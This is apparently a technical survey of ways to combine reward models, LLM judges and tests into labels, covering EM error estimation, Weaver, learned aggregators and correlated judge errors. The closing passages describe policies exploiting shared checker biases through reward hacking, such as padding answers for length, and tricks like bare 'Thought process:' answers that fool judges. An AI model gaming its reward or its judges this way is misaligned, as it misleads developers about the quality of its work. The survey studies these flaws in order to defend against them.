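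Saturating transforms keep the sum but limit how much any one checker can add. Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, subtract a reference value c from each reward model's score and take the logarithm of the logistic function:

$$u = \log \sigma(r - c)$$

The transformed score approaches 0 as the original score rises and keeps falling as the original drops. Suppose one answer has centred scores of 4 and −2 and another has 1 and 1. Both sum to 2, but their transformed scores sum to −2.15 and −0.63. Raising the first answer's 4 to 100 would add only 0.02 to its transformed total. Adding logarithms is the same as multiplying probabilities, so the total is the logarithm of the probability that the answer is good in every respect, provided the separate judgments are independent. In experiments on making a model both helpful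 and harmless, Wang and colleagues found substantial improvements over untransformed scores.

The reference value sets the point where extra quality stops raising the score. *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* (2026) proposes a transform for rubric scores that levels off at low and high points estimated from the current group of candidates. It removes only differences beyond the group's typical low and high scores, so it keeps finer distinctions than a yes-or-no cut-off would.

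None of these rules helps when one criterion makes sense only if another holds. For example, a checklist for an image might include whether there is a dog and whether the dog's collar is red. If there is no dog, a judge may still approve a red collar on something else. Ban and colleagues arrange the questions in a graph, and if one fails, they also fail every question that depends on it. *Mitigating False Credit Propagation* (2026) uses probabilities to adjust each criterion's score according to the criteria it depends on, then adds up the adjusted scores.

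### The four programs under each rule

Products and minimums need scores that are never negative and share a range. The table below uses the reward model's scores divided by 4 and the judge's grades divided by 10. These divisors are arbitrary, as most such choices are. The saturating rule uses the standard scores from the earlier table.

| Rule | Order | Can a high score buy off a failure? |
|---|---|---|
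| Raw sum | B, C, A, D | Yes, most easily for checkers with wide-ranging scores |
| Sum of standard scores | B, C, D, A | Yes |
| Sum of ranks | B, C, then A and D tied | Yes |
| Sum after log-logistic transform | B, C, D, A | Only to a limited extent |
| Product | B, C, D, A | Yes, unless a score is zero |
| Minimum | B, C, D, A | No |
| Gate: all tests must pass | Only A and D remain | Not a failed test |
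| Priority: tests, linter, judge, reward model | D, A, B, C | Not a failure on a higher-priority check |

Most of the rules agree on B and C, including the product and the minimum, which are the strictest about failure. These two place C above D because the reward model gives D only 0.1 after rescaling, and they give A zero for a style violation. Both let any checker veto a response, even a checker that shouldn't have that power. Only the gate and the priority order treat passing the tests as more important than anything else, and they reverse the result.

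The gate leaves A and D, and which one wins depends on whether the developer standardizes the scores before or after applying the gate. On the standard scores already computed from all four programs, D wins by −1.25 to −2.32. If the developer applies the gate first and standardizes only the two survivors, each checker that separates them contributes 1 to one program and −1 to the other, however large or small the gap between their original scores. The linter scores D higher, while the reward model and judge score A higher, so A wins by 1 to −1.

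## Estimating how far to trust each checker

Adding up the four checkers' scores made program B the winner, while a gate on the unit tests ruled it out. The right choice depends on how reliable each checker is. A developer with plenty of trusted labels can measure this by counting how many correct and incorrect programs each checker passes. Most developers have few or no such labels, so they have to estimate reliability from the checkers' own verdicts.

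### Error tables without an answer key

The standard method comes from medical statistics. *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm* (Dawid and Skene, 1979) presents a way to estimate how often individual observers make mistakes in patient records when the true entries are unknown. Each observer has an error table, or confusion matrix, which lists the probability of each verdict for each true label.

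A table of a checker's pass rates on correct and incorrect outputs is more informative than a single accuracy figure. Suppose a checker passes 95 percent of correct programs and 40 percent of incorrect ones. If half the programs are correct, its accuracy is 77.5 percent, but nearly nine in ten of its mistakes are false passes. A pass from this checker is therefore much less reliable than a fail.

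With the true labels, a developer could fill in the tables by counting. With the tables, Bayes' rule would give the probability of each label. Dawid and Skene had neither, so they alternated between the two:

1. Guess the labels, for example by treating the share of checkers that passed a program as the probability that it is correct.
2. Fill in each checker's error table as if those probabilities were right.
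3. Use the tables to recalculate the probabilities.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers settle.

Let p_i(k) be the current probability that item *i* has true label *k*, and let z_im be checker *m*'s verdict on that item. Step 2 estimates the chance that the checker gives verdict *l* when the truth is *k*:

$$\theta^{(m)}_{k,l} = \frac{\sum_{i:\,z_{im}=l} p_i(k)}{\sum_i p_i(k)}$$

Step 3 then multiplies the relevant table entries together, along with π_k, the overall share of items with label *k* (which step 2 also updates, as the average of the probabilities):

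$$p_i(k) \propto \pi_k \prod_m \theta^{(m)}_{k,\,z_{im}}$$

For example, suppose a checker passes three programs whose current probabilities of being correct are 0.9, 0.8 and 0.3, and fails one whose probability is 0.5. Together the four count as 2.5 correct programs and 1.5 incorrect ones. The checker passed 2.0 of the correct programs and 1.0 of the incorrect ones, so its estimated pass rates are 80 percent and 67 percent. It barely separates correct programs from incorrect ones, so its verdicts will have little effect in the next round.

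Dawid and Skene called the procedure, known as the EM algorithm, "slow but sure". From verdicts alone, it needs at least three checkers. Two pass-or-fail checkers produce four combinations of verdicts, whose frequencies give only three independent numbers, but the model has five unknowns: two error rates per checker and the share of correct items. A third checker gives seven numbers for seven unknowns. *Empirical Study on the Characteristics and Evolution of AI-usage in GitHub Repositories* (2026) applied the method to two language models that classified code comments, anchoring the estimates with 400 human labels.

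Even with many checkers, the verdicts alone don't determine which group of items is correct. Swapping the labels "correct" and "incorrect" throughout, and changing the error tables to match, leaves the model's fit unchanged. *Can We Trust This Evaluation?* (2026), which applied Dawid and Skene's model to judges, chose the version that agreed better with the majority vote, a method that works only if the majority is usually right.

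The model also assumes that a checker makes mistakes at the same rate on easy and hard items with the same true label. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) describes a later model, GLAD, that drops this assumption. GLAD gives each rater an ability α and each item an easiness β, and sets the probability of a correct verdict to σ(αβ). When β is near zero, even an able rater is guessing. When β is negative, able raters are more often wrong than right, as on a trick question.

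*Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (2026) uses Dawid and Skene's method to make preference pairs from the labels of human raters, who can prefer either answer or call a tie. The method estimates each rater's error table, takes the most probable label for each comparison, and drops the comparisons it labels as ties, because preference training needs a winner. The calculation doesn't require the raters to be human, so a developer can use it in the same way with judges.

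### Accuracy from agreement

Dawid and Skene's method is a form of weak supervision, which builds labels by combining many unreliable sources, such as crowd workers and hand-written rules. Another weak supervision method skips the alternating steps and calculates each checker's accuracy directly from how often pairs of checkers agree.

Both methods commonly assume conditional independence, meaning that checkers make their mistakes independently given the truth. Under this assumption, if an answer is wrong, knowing that one checker passed it doesn't help predict whether another did. Checkers that tend to miss the same errors violate this assumption, as the next section explains.

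The simplest case is a checker that is right with the same probability *p* on correct and incorrect answers. Two such checkers agree when both are right or both are wrong. Writing *a* for 2*p* − 1, which is 0 for a coin toss and 1 for a perfect checker, gives

$$P(\text{agree}) = p_i p_j + (1-p_i)(1-p_j) = \frac{1 + a_i a_j}{2}$$

Suppose the first of three checkers agrees with each of the others 58 percent of the time, and those two agree with each other 52 percent of the time. The products of their *a* values are then 0.16, 0.16 and 0.04. Multiplying the two products that involve the first checker and dividing by the third leaves only that checker's value:

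$$a_1^2 = \frac{(a_1a_2)(a_1a_3)}{a_2a_3} = \frac{0.16 \times 0.16}{0.04} = 0.64$$

So we can calculate, without any true labels, that a₁ is 0.8, which means the first checker is 90 percent accurate. The other two have values of 0.2, or 60 percent accuracy.

However, the result is sensitive to small errors. If the two weaker checkers agreed on 53 percent of the sample instead of 52, the first checker's estimated accuracy would drop to 83 percent. At 51 percent agreement, the formula would give an accuracy above 100 percent. An agreement rate near one half has a standard error of one percentage point even with 2,500 answers, so this method needs a lot of data. More checkers also help, because every pair adds an equation.

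The square root also has a negative solution, in which the three checkers are 10, 40 and 40 percent accurate but have the same agreement rates. Developers therefore have to assume that most of their checkers do better than chance.

### From accuracy to weight

Once the developer has error rates, Bayes' rule determines how much each vote should count. Under conditional independence, the likelihoods of the votes multiply, so their logarithms add:

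$$\log\frac{P(\text{correct}\mid \text{votes})}{P(\text{incorrect}\mid \text{votes})} = \log\frac{\pi}{1-\pi} + \sum_m \log\frac{P(s_m\mid \text{correct})}{P(s_m\mid \text{incorrect})}$$

Here π is the share of answers that are correct and s_m is checker *m*'s vote. If a checker has the same accuracy *p* on correct and incorrect answers, a yes vote adds the log-odds weight, log(*p*/(1 − *p*)), and a no vote subtracts it. The weight is zero at 50 percent accuracy and negative below that, so the formula reverses the votes of a checker that is usually wrong.

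Suppose the 90 percent checker votes yes, the two 60 percent checkers vote no, and correct and incorrect answers are equally common. The yes has a weight of log 9, or 2.20, and each no has a weight of log 1.5, or 0.41. Subtracting the two no weights from the yes weight gives log 4, or 1.39, so the odds are four to one that the answer is correct, a probability of 0.8, even though the majority voted no. It would take six no votes from 60 percent checkers to outweigh the one yes. If the weights were raw accuracies instead, the two no votes would outweigh the yes, 1.2 to 0.9.

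The probability also depends on the starting odds. If only one answer in five is correct, the same three votes give a probability of exactly 0.5. But the starting odds usually don't affect the ranking of candidates for the same prompt, because they add the same constant to every candidate's total. The ranking then depends on a weighted sum of votes, as in the previous section, but with weights that come from error rates.

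When a checker's error rates differ for correct and incorrect answers, its yes and no votes have different weights. The judge on MATH-500 described earlier passed 83.8 percent of correct answers and 33.6 percent of incorrect ones. A yes from that judge multiplies the odds that an answer is correct by 2.5, and a no divides them by 4.1. The rule in the same comparison passed no incorrect answers, so its yes would have an infinite weight and override every other checker. A developer would need to smooth this estimate, since a checker with no false passes in a sample may still produce some later.

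### How Weaver works

*Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* (Saad-Falcon, Buchanan and colleagues, 2025) applied weak supervision to language-model checkers in a system called Weaver. The checkers were 33 reward models and judges with 7 to 72 billion parameters. Their success rates at picking a correct answer differed by up to 37.5 points according to the main text, but an appendix gives spreads of 27.4 to 40.7 points, depending on the benchmark and the checkers' size.

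Weaver first rescales the scores to between 0 and 1 and turns them into votes. Judges already answer yes or no, but each reward model's score needs a cut-off. Weaver chooses the cut-offs using a labelled set of 1 percent of each benchmark, or about five to ten questions. It uses the same set to estimate the share of answers that are correct.

The cut-offs make a large difference. A fixed cut-off of 0.5 gave an average success rate of 79.0 percent over four benchmarks. With cut-offs based on 1 percent of the data, the rate was 84.5 percent in one ablation and 87.5 percent in another. In both, labelling more than 5 percent brought no further gain. Converting scores to votes still discards information. A logistic regression that Saad-Falcon and colleagues fitted with full labels did 2.9 to 6.4 points better on raw scores than on votes.

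Next, Weaver drops checkers whose votes are too one-sided. If between 20 and 80 percent of the answers are correct, it removes any checker that passes less than 20 or more than 80 percent. If fewer than 20 percent are correct, it removes only checkers that pass more than 80 percent, and if more than 80 percent are correct, only those that pass less than 20 percent. The rule depends on the share of correct answers because a checker that passes nearly everything is useless when half the answers are wrong but may be accurate when almost all are right. Dropping one-sided checkers raised the average success rate from 79.4 to 85.2 percent, mostly because of GPQA Diamond, where it rose from 52.0 to 72.7 percent. *VoirDire* (2026), another method for combining judges, uses a simpler screen, removing judges that often return invalid scores or give every item the same score.

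Weaver then estimates two numbers for each remaining checker: *t*, the share of correct answers it passes, and *f*, the share of incorrect answers it passes. For any two checkers, conditional independence gives

$$P(S_i = 1, S_j = 1) = \pi\, t_i t_j + (1-\pi)\, f_i f_j$$

Similar equations cover the other three combinations of votes. Each checker's overall pass rate must also satisfy

$$P(S_i = 1) = \pi\, t_i + (1-\pi)\, f_i$$

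The left-hand sides come from counting votes, and π comes from the labelled set. All 33 checkers would give 528 pairs but only 66 unknown rates, so no set of rates would fit every equation exactly. Weaver searches for the rates that minimize the sum of squared differences between the two sides of the equations.

Weaver uses these rates in the log-odds sum above to calculate each answer's posterior, which is its probability of being correct given the votes. It then picks the answer with the highest posterior.

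Running more than 30 models on every answer takes a lot of computation, so Saad-Falcon and colleagues also used distillation, in which a small model learns to imitate a larger system. They trained a single model of about 400 million parameters to predict the posterior from the question and answer, and it kept 98.7 percent of Weaver's accuracy. The paper reports a 99.97 percent reduction in computation, but it also reports that checking 100 answers took 35.35 exaFLOPs with the full set and 1.01 with the small model, a reduction of 97 percent.

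### What the estimated weights add

In the main experiments, the language model Llama 3.3 70B Instruct wrote 100 answers to each question, and each method chose one:

| Method | GPQA Diamond | Average of four benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| First answer, no checking | 42.9% | 68.4% |
| Most common answer | 47.4% | 72.2% |
| Best reward model on a public ranking | 49.7% | 72.7% |
| Plain average of ten top reward models | 41.3% | 69.1% |
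| Weaver | 72.1% | 87.7% |
| Perfect checker | 81.0% | 91.9% |

The 18.6-point gap between Weaver and the plain average overstates the benefit of estimated weights, because the two rows use different checkers. When both methods used the same checkers, Weaver's lead ranged from 2.4 to 10.1 points. Much of the gap therefore comes from using more and better-chosen checkers.

With every answer labelled, weights learned from the true labels beat a plain average by up to 11.2 points. With labels for only 1 percent of the data, accuracy fell by 20.1 percent on average. A logistic regression trained on that 1 percent chose a correct answer on 70.5 percent of the MATH500 problems, worse than the 78.0 percent from taking the first answer without checking it. A few labelled questions are not enough to fit 33 weights, but Weaver uses them only to estimate the share of correct answers and set the cut-offs.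 It estimates the checkers' error rates from unlabelled votes. *Calibrate, Don't Curate* (2026) compares calibrating every judge with selecting a smaller panel when the labelling budget is limited, and favours calibration.

Agreement among checkers also indicated how far to trust them on a given question. In an online summary of *Weaver*, Saad‑Falcon, Buchanan and Chen report that single checkers were right 43 to 62 percent of the time on GPQA Diamond. When more than 20 agreed, their joint choice was right 91 percent of the time, compared with 48 percent when they split evenly. A developer could keep the questions with strong agreement and send the rest to a person, although unanimous checkers can still make the same mistake.

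GLAD's treatment of easy and hard items suggests that one set of error rates per benchmark may be too coarse. Saad-Falcon and colleagues sorted questions by difficulty and tuned Weaver separately for each group. This raised the average from 70.0 to 74.8 percent with models of 8 billion parameters or fewer, but only from 87.7 to 88.7 percent with the larger ones. They used true labels to measure difficulty, so a developer without those labels should expect a smaller gain. Some training methods go further and estimate reliability for each pair, as the section on training losses describes.

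### Evidence from training

All of these Weaver results concern choosing an answer at test time, without changing the model that wrote the answers. Saad-Falcon and colleagues left the use of Weaver's labels in training to future work. Good selection does not guarantee good preference pairs, because putting one correct answer at the top of the list is enough for selection but doesn't ensure that the preferred answer in each pair is really better than the rejected one.

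*Beyond Strict Verification*, a Stanford course project by Saad-Falcon and Juravsky, is a small trial of using a distilled Weaver model to label pairs for DPO. Their policy, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, generated 256 solutions to each of 372 mathematics problems. For each problem, they formed 24 pairs by matching solutions with scores in the top half to solutions with scores in the bottom half. A second version used only the top and bottom quarters. Each version had 8,928 pairs, and training took about 1,100 steps.

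Neither trained model beat the original on the 128 problems kept for testing. The version with halves was more stable and ended up better than the version with quarters. A comparison with the true answers shows how few pairs were useful:

| Preferred solution | Rejected solution | Halves | Quarters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | Incorrect | 14.1% | 16.3% |
| Incorrect | Correct | 7.9% | 7.0% |
| Correct | Correct | 18.6% | 17.2% |
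| Incorrect | Incorrect | 59.5% | 59.5% |

More than three quarters of the pairs contained two correct or two incorrect solutions. Among the rest, the label was right 64 percent of the time with halves and 70 percent with quarters, which is far from reliable. The scores were still somewhat informative, since keeping only the top-scoring half of the solutions raised the share of correct ones for 67 percent of problems and lowered it for 21 percent.

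This is weak evidence against Weaver's labels. The policy was very small, and the labels came from the distilled model, not the full set of checkers. No comparison run used pairs built from true answers, so it is hard to tell whether the labels or the training set-up caused the failure. Forming pairs by rank within each problem also guaranteed many poor pairs, because when every solution to a problem is wrong, the top half is wrong too.

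Other training results are more encouraging. Peng and colleagues found that DPO on their equally weighted scores consistently beat DPO on the original UltraFeedback labels from GPT-4. This supports combining checkers, but it doesn't show whether weighting them by estimated reliability would help.

*A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) tests whether how often a checker agrees with a stronger one predicts the trained policy's performance in reinforcement learning with rubrics. The paper argues that training is robust to erroneous rewards, which would make precise reliability estimates less valuable. But the stronger checker can also be wrong, and the study does not identify which kinds of error harm training most.

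### Aggregators fitted to ratings

Qualities such as clarity or helpfulness may have no correct value to estimate. A developer can instead collect overall ratings for some answers and train a small model, called an aggregator, to predict the rating from the checkers' scores. An aggregator can learn scales and weights together. It can also learn relationships that a weighted sum misses, such as conciseness helping only up to a point.

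In *Approximating Human Preferences Using a Multi-Judge Learned System*, Sprejer, Avalos and colleagues (2025) compared several aggregators on 2,000 examples from UltraFeedback. Each of ten judges scored the answers on a single quality, such as truthfulness or creativity. Although the title refers to human preferences, a language model produced the target ratings while playing one of 14 characters, including a child, a professor and a chief executive.

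The table shows R², the share of the variation in ratings that each method explained, where 1 is perfect prediction:

| Method | R² |
|---|---|
| Small neural network | 0.578 |
| Generalized additive model | 0.575 |
| Straight line fitted to a simple score | 0.544 |
| Average of ten judges, fixed scaling | 0.498 |
| Best single judge, fixed scaling | 0.353 |

A generalized additive model fits a separate curve to each judge's scores and adds the results. It did almost as well as the neural network, and a developer can inspect its curves. Both beat the plain average by about 15 percent, but much of that gain may not matter for preference pairs. The straight-line method only rescales a simple score, such as the judges' average, and rescaling with an upward-sloping line never changes which of two answers scores higher. Sprejer and colleagues did not report how well the methods ranked answers.

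The choice of target mattered more than the choice of aggregator. The additive model's R² rose from 0.575 to 0.695 when the target was the average rating from all 14 characters instead of the rating from one chosen at random. For individual characters, it ranged from 0.442 for the child to 0.693 for the student. Sprejer and colleagues suggest that some characters rated more consistently than others.

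Sprejer and colleagues also tested how unreliable judges affect the result by distorting the judges' scores in five ways, for example by making judges too harsh, too generous or less likely to use extreme scores. The plain average lost up to 40 percent of its R², while the fitted aggregators stayed fairly stable, the additive model most of all. They attribute this stability to the correction that an aggregator learns for each judge in training. If a judge's scores shifted after training, for instance because of a model update, that correction would no longer fit and a developer would need to refit the aggregator. All five distortions preserved each judge's ranking of the answers, so they did not test a judge that starts to prefer worse answers.

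Errors in the target ratings were harder to correct. With random noise in 30 percent of the training ratings, R² stayed above 0.50. It fell below 0.40 when half the ratings were consistently too high or too low, or squeezed into the range from 2 to 8. Squeezing may harm preference labels less than the drop in R² suggests, because it keeps the order of the answers, while R² also penalizes errors of scale.

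A judge's fitted weight measures how well its scores predict the ratings, which may differ from how important the quality it checks is. In the additive model, truthfulness and instruction-following were among the most important judges, while harmlessness was among the least. If nearly all the answers in a sample are harmless, a harmlessness judge can explain little of the variation in their ratings, and an aggregator may give it almost no weight. A developer who wants to reject the rare harmful answer would need to keep harmlessness as a separate pass/fail check.

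## When checkers make the same mistakes

The weights in the previous section depend on checkers making their mistakes independently. Suppose three checkers are each right 80 percent of the time, and all three pass an answer that started with even odds of being correct. Each pass multiplies the odds by 4, giving 64 to 1, or a probability of 98.5 percent. But if two of the checkers always copy the third, their passes add no information, and the probability is only 80 percent.

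Shared errors also distort the reliability estimates. In the earlier example, one checker has 90 percent accuracy and two have 60 percent, so the accurate checker agrees with each of the others 58 percent of the time. If the two weaker checkers make exactly the same mistakes, they agree with each other 100 percent of the time instead of 52. The agreement formula then gives the best checker an accuracy of 58 percent and the other two 100 percent. A developer who turned these figures into weights would ignore the most accurate checker.

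### Counting effective votes

Survey statisticians have a measure for samples whose members resemble one another, and it works for checkers too. Record each checker's verdict on each item as 1 if it is wrong and 0 if it is right, then calculate the correlation between every pair of checkers. With *k* checkers and a mean correlation of *r*, the effective number of votes is

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1 + (k-1)\,r}$$

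The formula comes from the variance of an average, as Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, explain. If each checker's error has variance σ², the average of *k* independent errors has variance σ²/*k*. With correlated errors, the variance is

$$\sigma^2\left(\frac{1}{k} + \frac{k-1}{k}\,r\right) = \frac{\sigma^2}{n_{\text{eff}}}$$

The effective number of votes therefore equals the number of checkers when they are uncorrelated and falls to one when they are perfectly correlated. Nine judges with a mean correlation *r* of 0.391 count as 9/(1 + 8 × 0.391) = 9/4.128, or 2.18 votes. As more judges with the same mean correlation are added, the total approaches 1/*r*, or 2.56 votes, so a hundred more would add less than half a vote.

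### Nine judges from seven companies

Kohli (2026) measured the correlation of 0.391 in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, which tested nine models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Alibaba, Mistral and DeepSeek as judges. For MNLI and SNLI, the judges decided whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. For AlphaNLI, they chose the more plausible of two hypotheses. Kohli took 1,000 items from each of these three datasets, split equally among low, medium and high human disagreement. Each item had labels from 100 people, and the most common label counted as correct. A fourth test used 1,000 preference pairs from RewardBench, which have fixed answers.

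Kohli simulated independent judges to find out how well they would have done. The simulation was based on how often each judge gave each answer for each correct label, calculated separately for the three levels of human disagreement. For each item, it drew each judge's vote independently from those rates, took the majority, and repeated this 10,000 times.

| Dataset | Effective votes | Panel majority | Best single judge | Simulated independent panel |
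|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 2.18 | 72.0% | 71.8% | 94.0% |
| SNLI | 2.35 | 77.7% | 84.2% | 91.7% |
| AlphaNLI | 2.48 | 88.7% | 91.2% | 96.3% |
| RewardBench | 1.99 | 92.7% | 95.5% | 99.5% |

The panel was 7 to 22 points less accurate than its simulated counterpart, and it never clearly beat its best member. On MNLI, dropping any one of six judges would have raised the panel's accuracy.

Unanimous votes were also less reliable than they would have been with independent judges. All nine judges gave the same answer on 319 MNLI items, and 90.9 percent of those answers were correct, compared with the more than 99.9 percent expected from independent judges. Unanimity was still informative, since accuracy was only 63.1 percent on items where any judge dissented. But a developer who kept only unanimous labels would have about one wrong label in eleven, and couldn't use disagreement among the judges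 to find the errors.

Part of the correlation could come from hard items, which any judge is more likely to get wrong. Kohli checked this by shuffling each judge's errors among items with similar human disagreement. The mean correlation fell to 0.060, so human disagreement explains little of the original correlation. Some items may be easy for people but hard for language models, and shared errors on those items are just as bad for labelling.

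Some of the errors are also debatable. All nine judges were wrong on 51 MNLI items, but 36 of these were in the third of items on which humans disagreed most, and on average 35 percent of the annotators had chosen the panel's answer. Debatable items can't fully explain the shared errors, because the mean correlation was even higher on RewardBench, at 0.440.

Choosing judges from different companies barely helped. The correlation between judges from the same company was only 0.047 higher than for other pairs. The three most correlated pairs were all from different companies, and the highest correlation was 0.603, between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Rewording the prompt or reversing the order of the labels made almost no difference. Asking the judges to reason step by step increased the correlation to 0.456 and lowered the panel's accuracy to 69.2 percent.

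Kohli then tried alternatives to majority voting. Dawid and Skene's method did worse than a majority vote on MNLI but better on AlphaNLI, where it closed 10.5 percent of the gap to the simulated panel. Weighting judges by their accuracy, measured with true labels, gained at most 0.2 points. A third method, which uses the correlations to choose weights that minimize the combined error, closed 20.6 percent of the gap on RewardBench but lost 2.5 points on AlphaNLI. Kohli excludes this method from the headline limit of 11 percent because it is unstable.

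Kohli concludes that the bottleneck is the judges, not the way of combining them, but the table only partly supports this. Giving all the weight to the best judge is also a way of combining them, and it would have closed 46 percent of the gap on SNLI. A developer needs trusted labels to identify that judge, but accuracy weighting needed them too. The previous section also showed that raw accuracies make poor weights.

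### Why weighting helped Weaver

Weaver's estimated weights beat a plain average of the same checkers by 2.4 to 10.1 points. One likely reason is that its checkers differed more in quality than Kohli's judges. Their success rates were up to 37.5 points apart, while the error rates of Kohli's judges on MNLI ranged only from 28.2 to 35.6 percent. Weighting can't help much when checkers are this similar. Under the log-odds formula for two possible answers, the best of Kohli's judges gets a weight of 0.93 and the worst 0.59, so any two judges can outvote the best one.

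The tasks also differ. Kohli's panel had to classify every item, while Weaver had to put one correct answer at the top of a list of 100. If all the checkers are too generous on a question and raise every answer's score by the same amount, the order stays the same. This error can make a pass-or-fail label wrong, but it doesn't affect a choice between answers to the same prompt. Preference pairs also rely on that kind of choice, so the only shared errors that affect them are those that favour some answers over others.

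The two results look further apart than they are because they use different baselines. Saad-Falcon and colleagues compared Weaver with simple methods that leave a lot of room for improvement. Kohli compared against the best judge, chosen using the true labels, and against an ideal panel that no one has built. Weaver might also have fallen well short if it had been compared with a simulated panel of 33 independent checkers.

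### What an average correlation can hide

Two panels of checkers with the same accuracies and the same pairwise correlations can perform very differently. For example, two panels might each have three checkers that are each wrong half the time. In the first panel, exactly two checkers are wrong on three quarters of the items and none are wrong on the rest, so the majority is right 25 percent of the time. In the second, exactly one is wrong on three quarters of the items and all three are wrong on the rest, so the majority is right 75 percent of the time. Every pairwise correlation is zero in both panels, so the formula gives three effective votes for each.

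In *Blind to the Pivotal Vote* (Shu, 2026), seven judges marked 3,241 programs as correct or incorrect by majority vote. Shu then replaced one randomly chosen judge's vote with the result of running 20 percent of each program's unit tests. The panel's accuracy rose from 82.4 to 84.3 percent, but the effective number of votes did not reflect this improvement. It went from 2.61 to 2.57, a change within the margin of error.

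Replacing one vote changes the count by at most one, so it can only reverse a decision when the judges split 4 to 3. The judges split this way on 16.2 percent of programs, and accuracy on those programs rose by 11.2 points. Accuracy did not change on the rest, so an average over all programs understates the gain on close votes.

The test results had an advantage in this experiment. A program counted as correct only if it passed the full set of tests, so running some of those tests could never reject a correct program. The judges rejected correct programs 33.7 percent of the time in close votes, compared with 7.5 percent in other votes. A checker that sometimes rejected correct programs as well as accepting incorrect ones might help less.

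Shu's result shows that a checker can be valuable without raising the effective number of votes. However, of the panel's 569 errors, 370 came on votes that were not close, so replacing one judge could not correct them. Always replacing a judge on the majority side, which amounts to giving the tests two votes, raised accuracy only to 85.6 percent, below both the best single judge (87.2 percent) and the partial tests alone (87.6 percent). A developer who can run tests should therefore give them much more weight than one vote in seven.

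### Modelling what checkers share

Instead of counting shared errors, a developer can try to remove them. *CARE*, short for confounder-aware aggregation for reliable evaluation (and unrelated to the veto formula of the same name), treats each judge's score as a mixture of the answer's true quality and other hidden factors that sway several judges at once, such as length or style. One version of the method works as follows:

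1. Calculate the inverse of the covariance matrix of the judges' scores. Its entries show which judges' scores remain related after accounting for all the others.
2. Split this matrix into a sparse part, which contains direct links between particular judges, and a low-rank part, which contains patterns that a few hidden factors produce across many judges.
3. Treat the strongest pattern in the low-rank part as quality and the rest as confounders.
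4. Weight the judges by how strongly the quality pattern appears in their scores.

A second version is for yes-or-no qualities. It sorts the judges into three groups that seem independent of one another, then estimates the hidden factors from how the groups' scores vary together.

*CARE* tested its method with 11 to 20 small judges on twelve datasets. The method had the lowest error on all six datasets with numerical ratings. The largest reported reduction in error, 26.8 percent on UltraFeedback, is relative to majority voting. The reduction was 9 percent relative to a plain average, which did much better than voting on that dataset.

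One of the two versions usually did best on the six classification and preference datasets, but which one varied. On SHP, a set of preference pairs, the three-group version was right 69.5 percent of the time, a simple majority vote 62.6 percent, and the other version 54.3 percent. A developer without labels would have trouble knowing which version to trust.

*CARE* also made some known tricks less successful. When an answer consisted only of "Thought process:", acceptance fell from 67.4 percent under a majority vote of judges to zero under *CARE*. For "Step by step", it fell only from 57.1 to 39.2 percent.

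The third step is the weak point because it assumes that judges agree mainly because they detect quality. Afrin and Shihab prove that scores alone can't confirm this. Suppose every judge gives an extra point to answers that sound confident. The scores would be the same if confident answers really were one point better and the judges scored them correctly. To tell these cases apart, a developer needs outside evidence or an assumption about which shared pattern in the scores reflects quality. *CARE* suggests using a small set of human ratings when its own assumption looks doubtful.

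The outside evidence has to be accurate. If a developer uses a stronger judge as a reference in place of the truth, that judge's mistakes look like errors that all the other checkers share. Afrin and Shihab show that using two references can cancel out this effect if their errors are unrelated, and they recommend references that work in different ways, such as an exact check and a separate judge.

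Another test compared *CARE* with other rules for choosing among 32 answers to each school mathematics problem, using five judges. A plain average picked a correct answer on 10.0 percent of the 120 test problems, *CARE* on 9.2 percent, and the best rules on 10.8 percent. None of these differences is statistically clear. The model that wrote the answers solved only about 3 percent of problems per attempt, so the test had little power to distinguish between the rules.

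### Asking one judge again

Developers often run the same judge several times and average the results, as in the checklist method. This reduces the randomness in the judge's output, but if the judge misinterprets an answer, it will probably do so in every run.

Zhang and Martinez (2025), in *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications*, measured how much repeating a check helps. Seven open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters decided whether an answer matched a reference, ten times per item under each of three prompts. On the part of the test with equal numbers of right and wrong answers, the correlation between repeated verdicts was between 0.50 and 0.93. Ten such verdicts are worth between 1.07 and 1.81 independent ones, according to the formula for effective votes. With the original prompt, the lowest correlation for any model was 0.503, so unlimited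 verdicts from that model would be worth only 1.99 independent ones. The correlation did not appear to depend on model size.

Running a judge repeatedly can also make it look more reliable than it is. When its ten verdicts on each item are highly correlated, most items get nearly ten passes or nearly none. If a statistical model assumes the verdicts are independent, this consistency makes its estimate of the judge's error rate too low. In all 42 combinations of judge, prompt and dataset, such a model underestimated the judge's total error rate (the share of wrong answers it passes plus the share of right answers it fails), by a median of 0.31. A developer who entered ten runs of one judge into Dawid and Skene's method as ten separate checkers would have the same problem.

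Zhang and Martinez replaced the independence assumption with a beta-binomial model. Each item gets its own probability of passing, drawn from a distribution that depends on whether the answer is correct. The model adds one parameter for the correlation between verdicts on the same item and requires at least five verdicts per item. It reduced the median error in the estimated total error rate to 0.13. On the balanced data, its 95 percent intervals for the rate of wrongly accepted answers contained the true value about 90 percent of the time, while the simpler model's intervals never did. When a judge passed right and wrong answers at nearly the same rate, the estimates still sorted them no better than chance.

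### What training does to shared errors

When checkers share an error, it affects more answers in training than in a fixed set, because the policy learns to produce the answers that trigger it. For example, if all nine checkers overrate long answers, the policy can reliably raise its score by writing more, whether or not the extra text is good. If only one checker had this bias, averaging the nine scores would leave just a small reward for length.

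Researchers first studied shared errors in ensembles, groups of reward models whose scores a developer combines. Two 2023 papers, one by Coste and colleagues and *Helping or Herding?* by Eisenstein, Nagpal and Agarwal, found that ensembles reduce reward hacking. *Helping or Herding?* also found that reward models worked better together when their training differed from pretraining onwards than when it differed only in the final fine-tuning. The policy still learned to exploit these better ensembles, because all their members had similar patterns of error.

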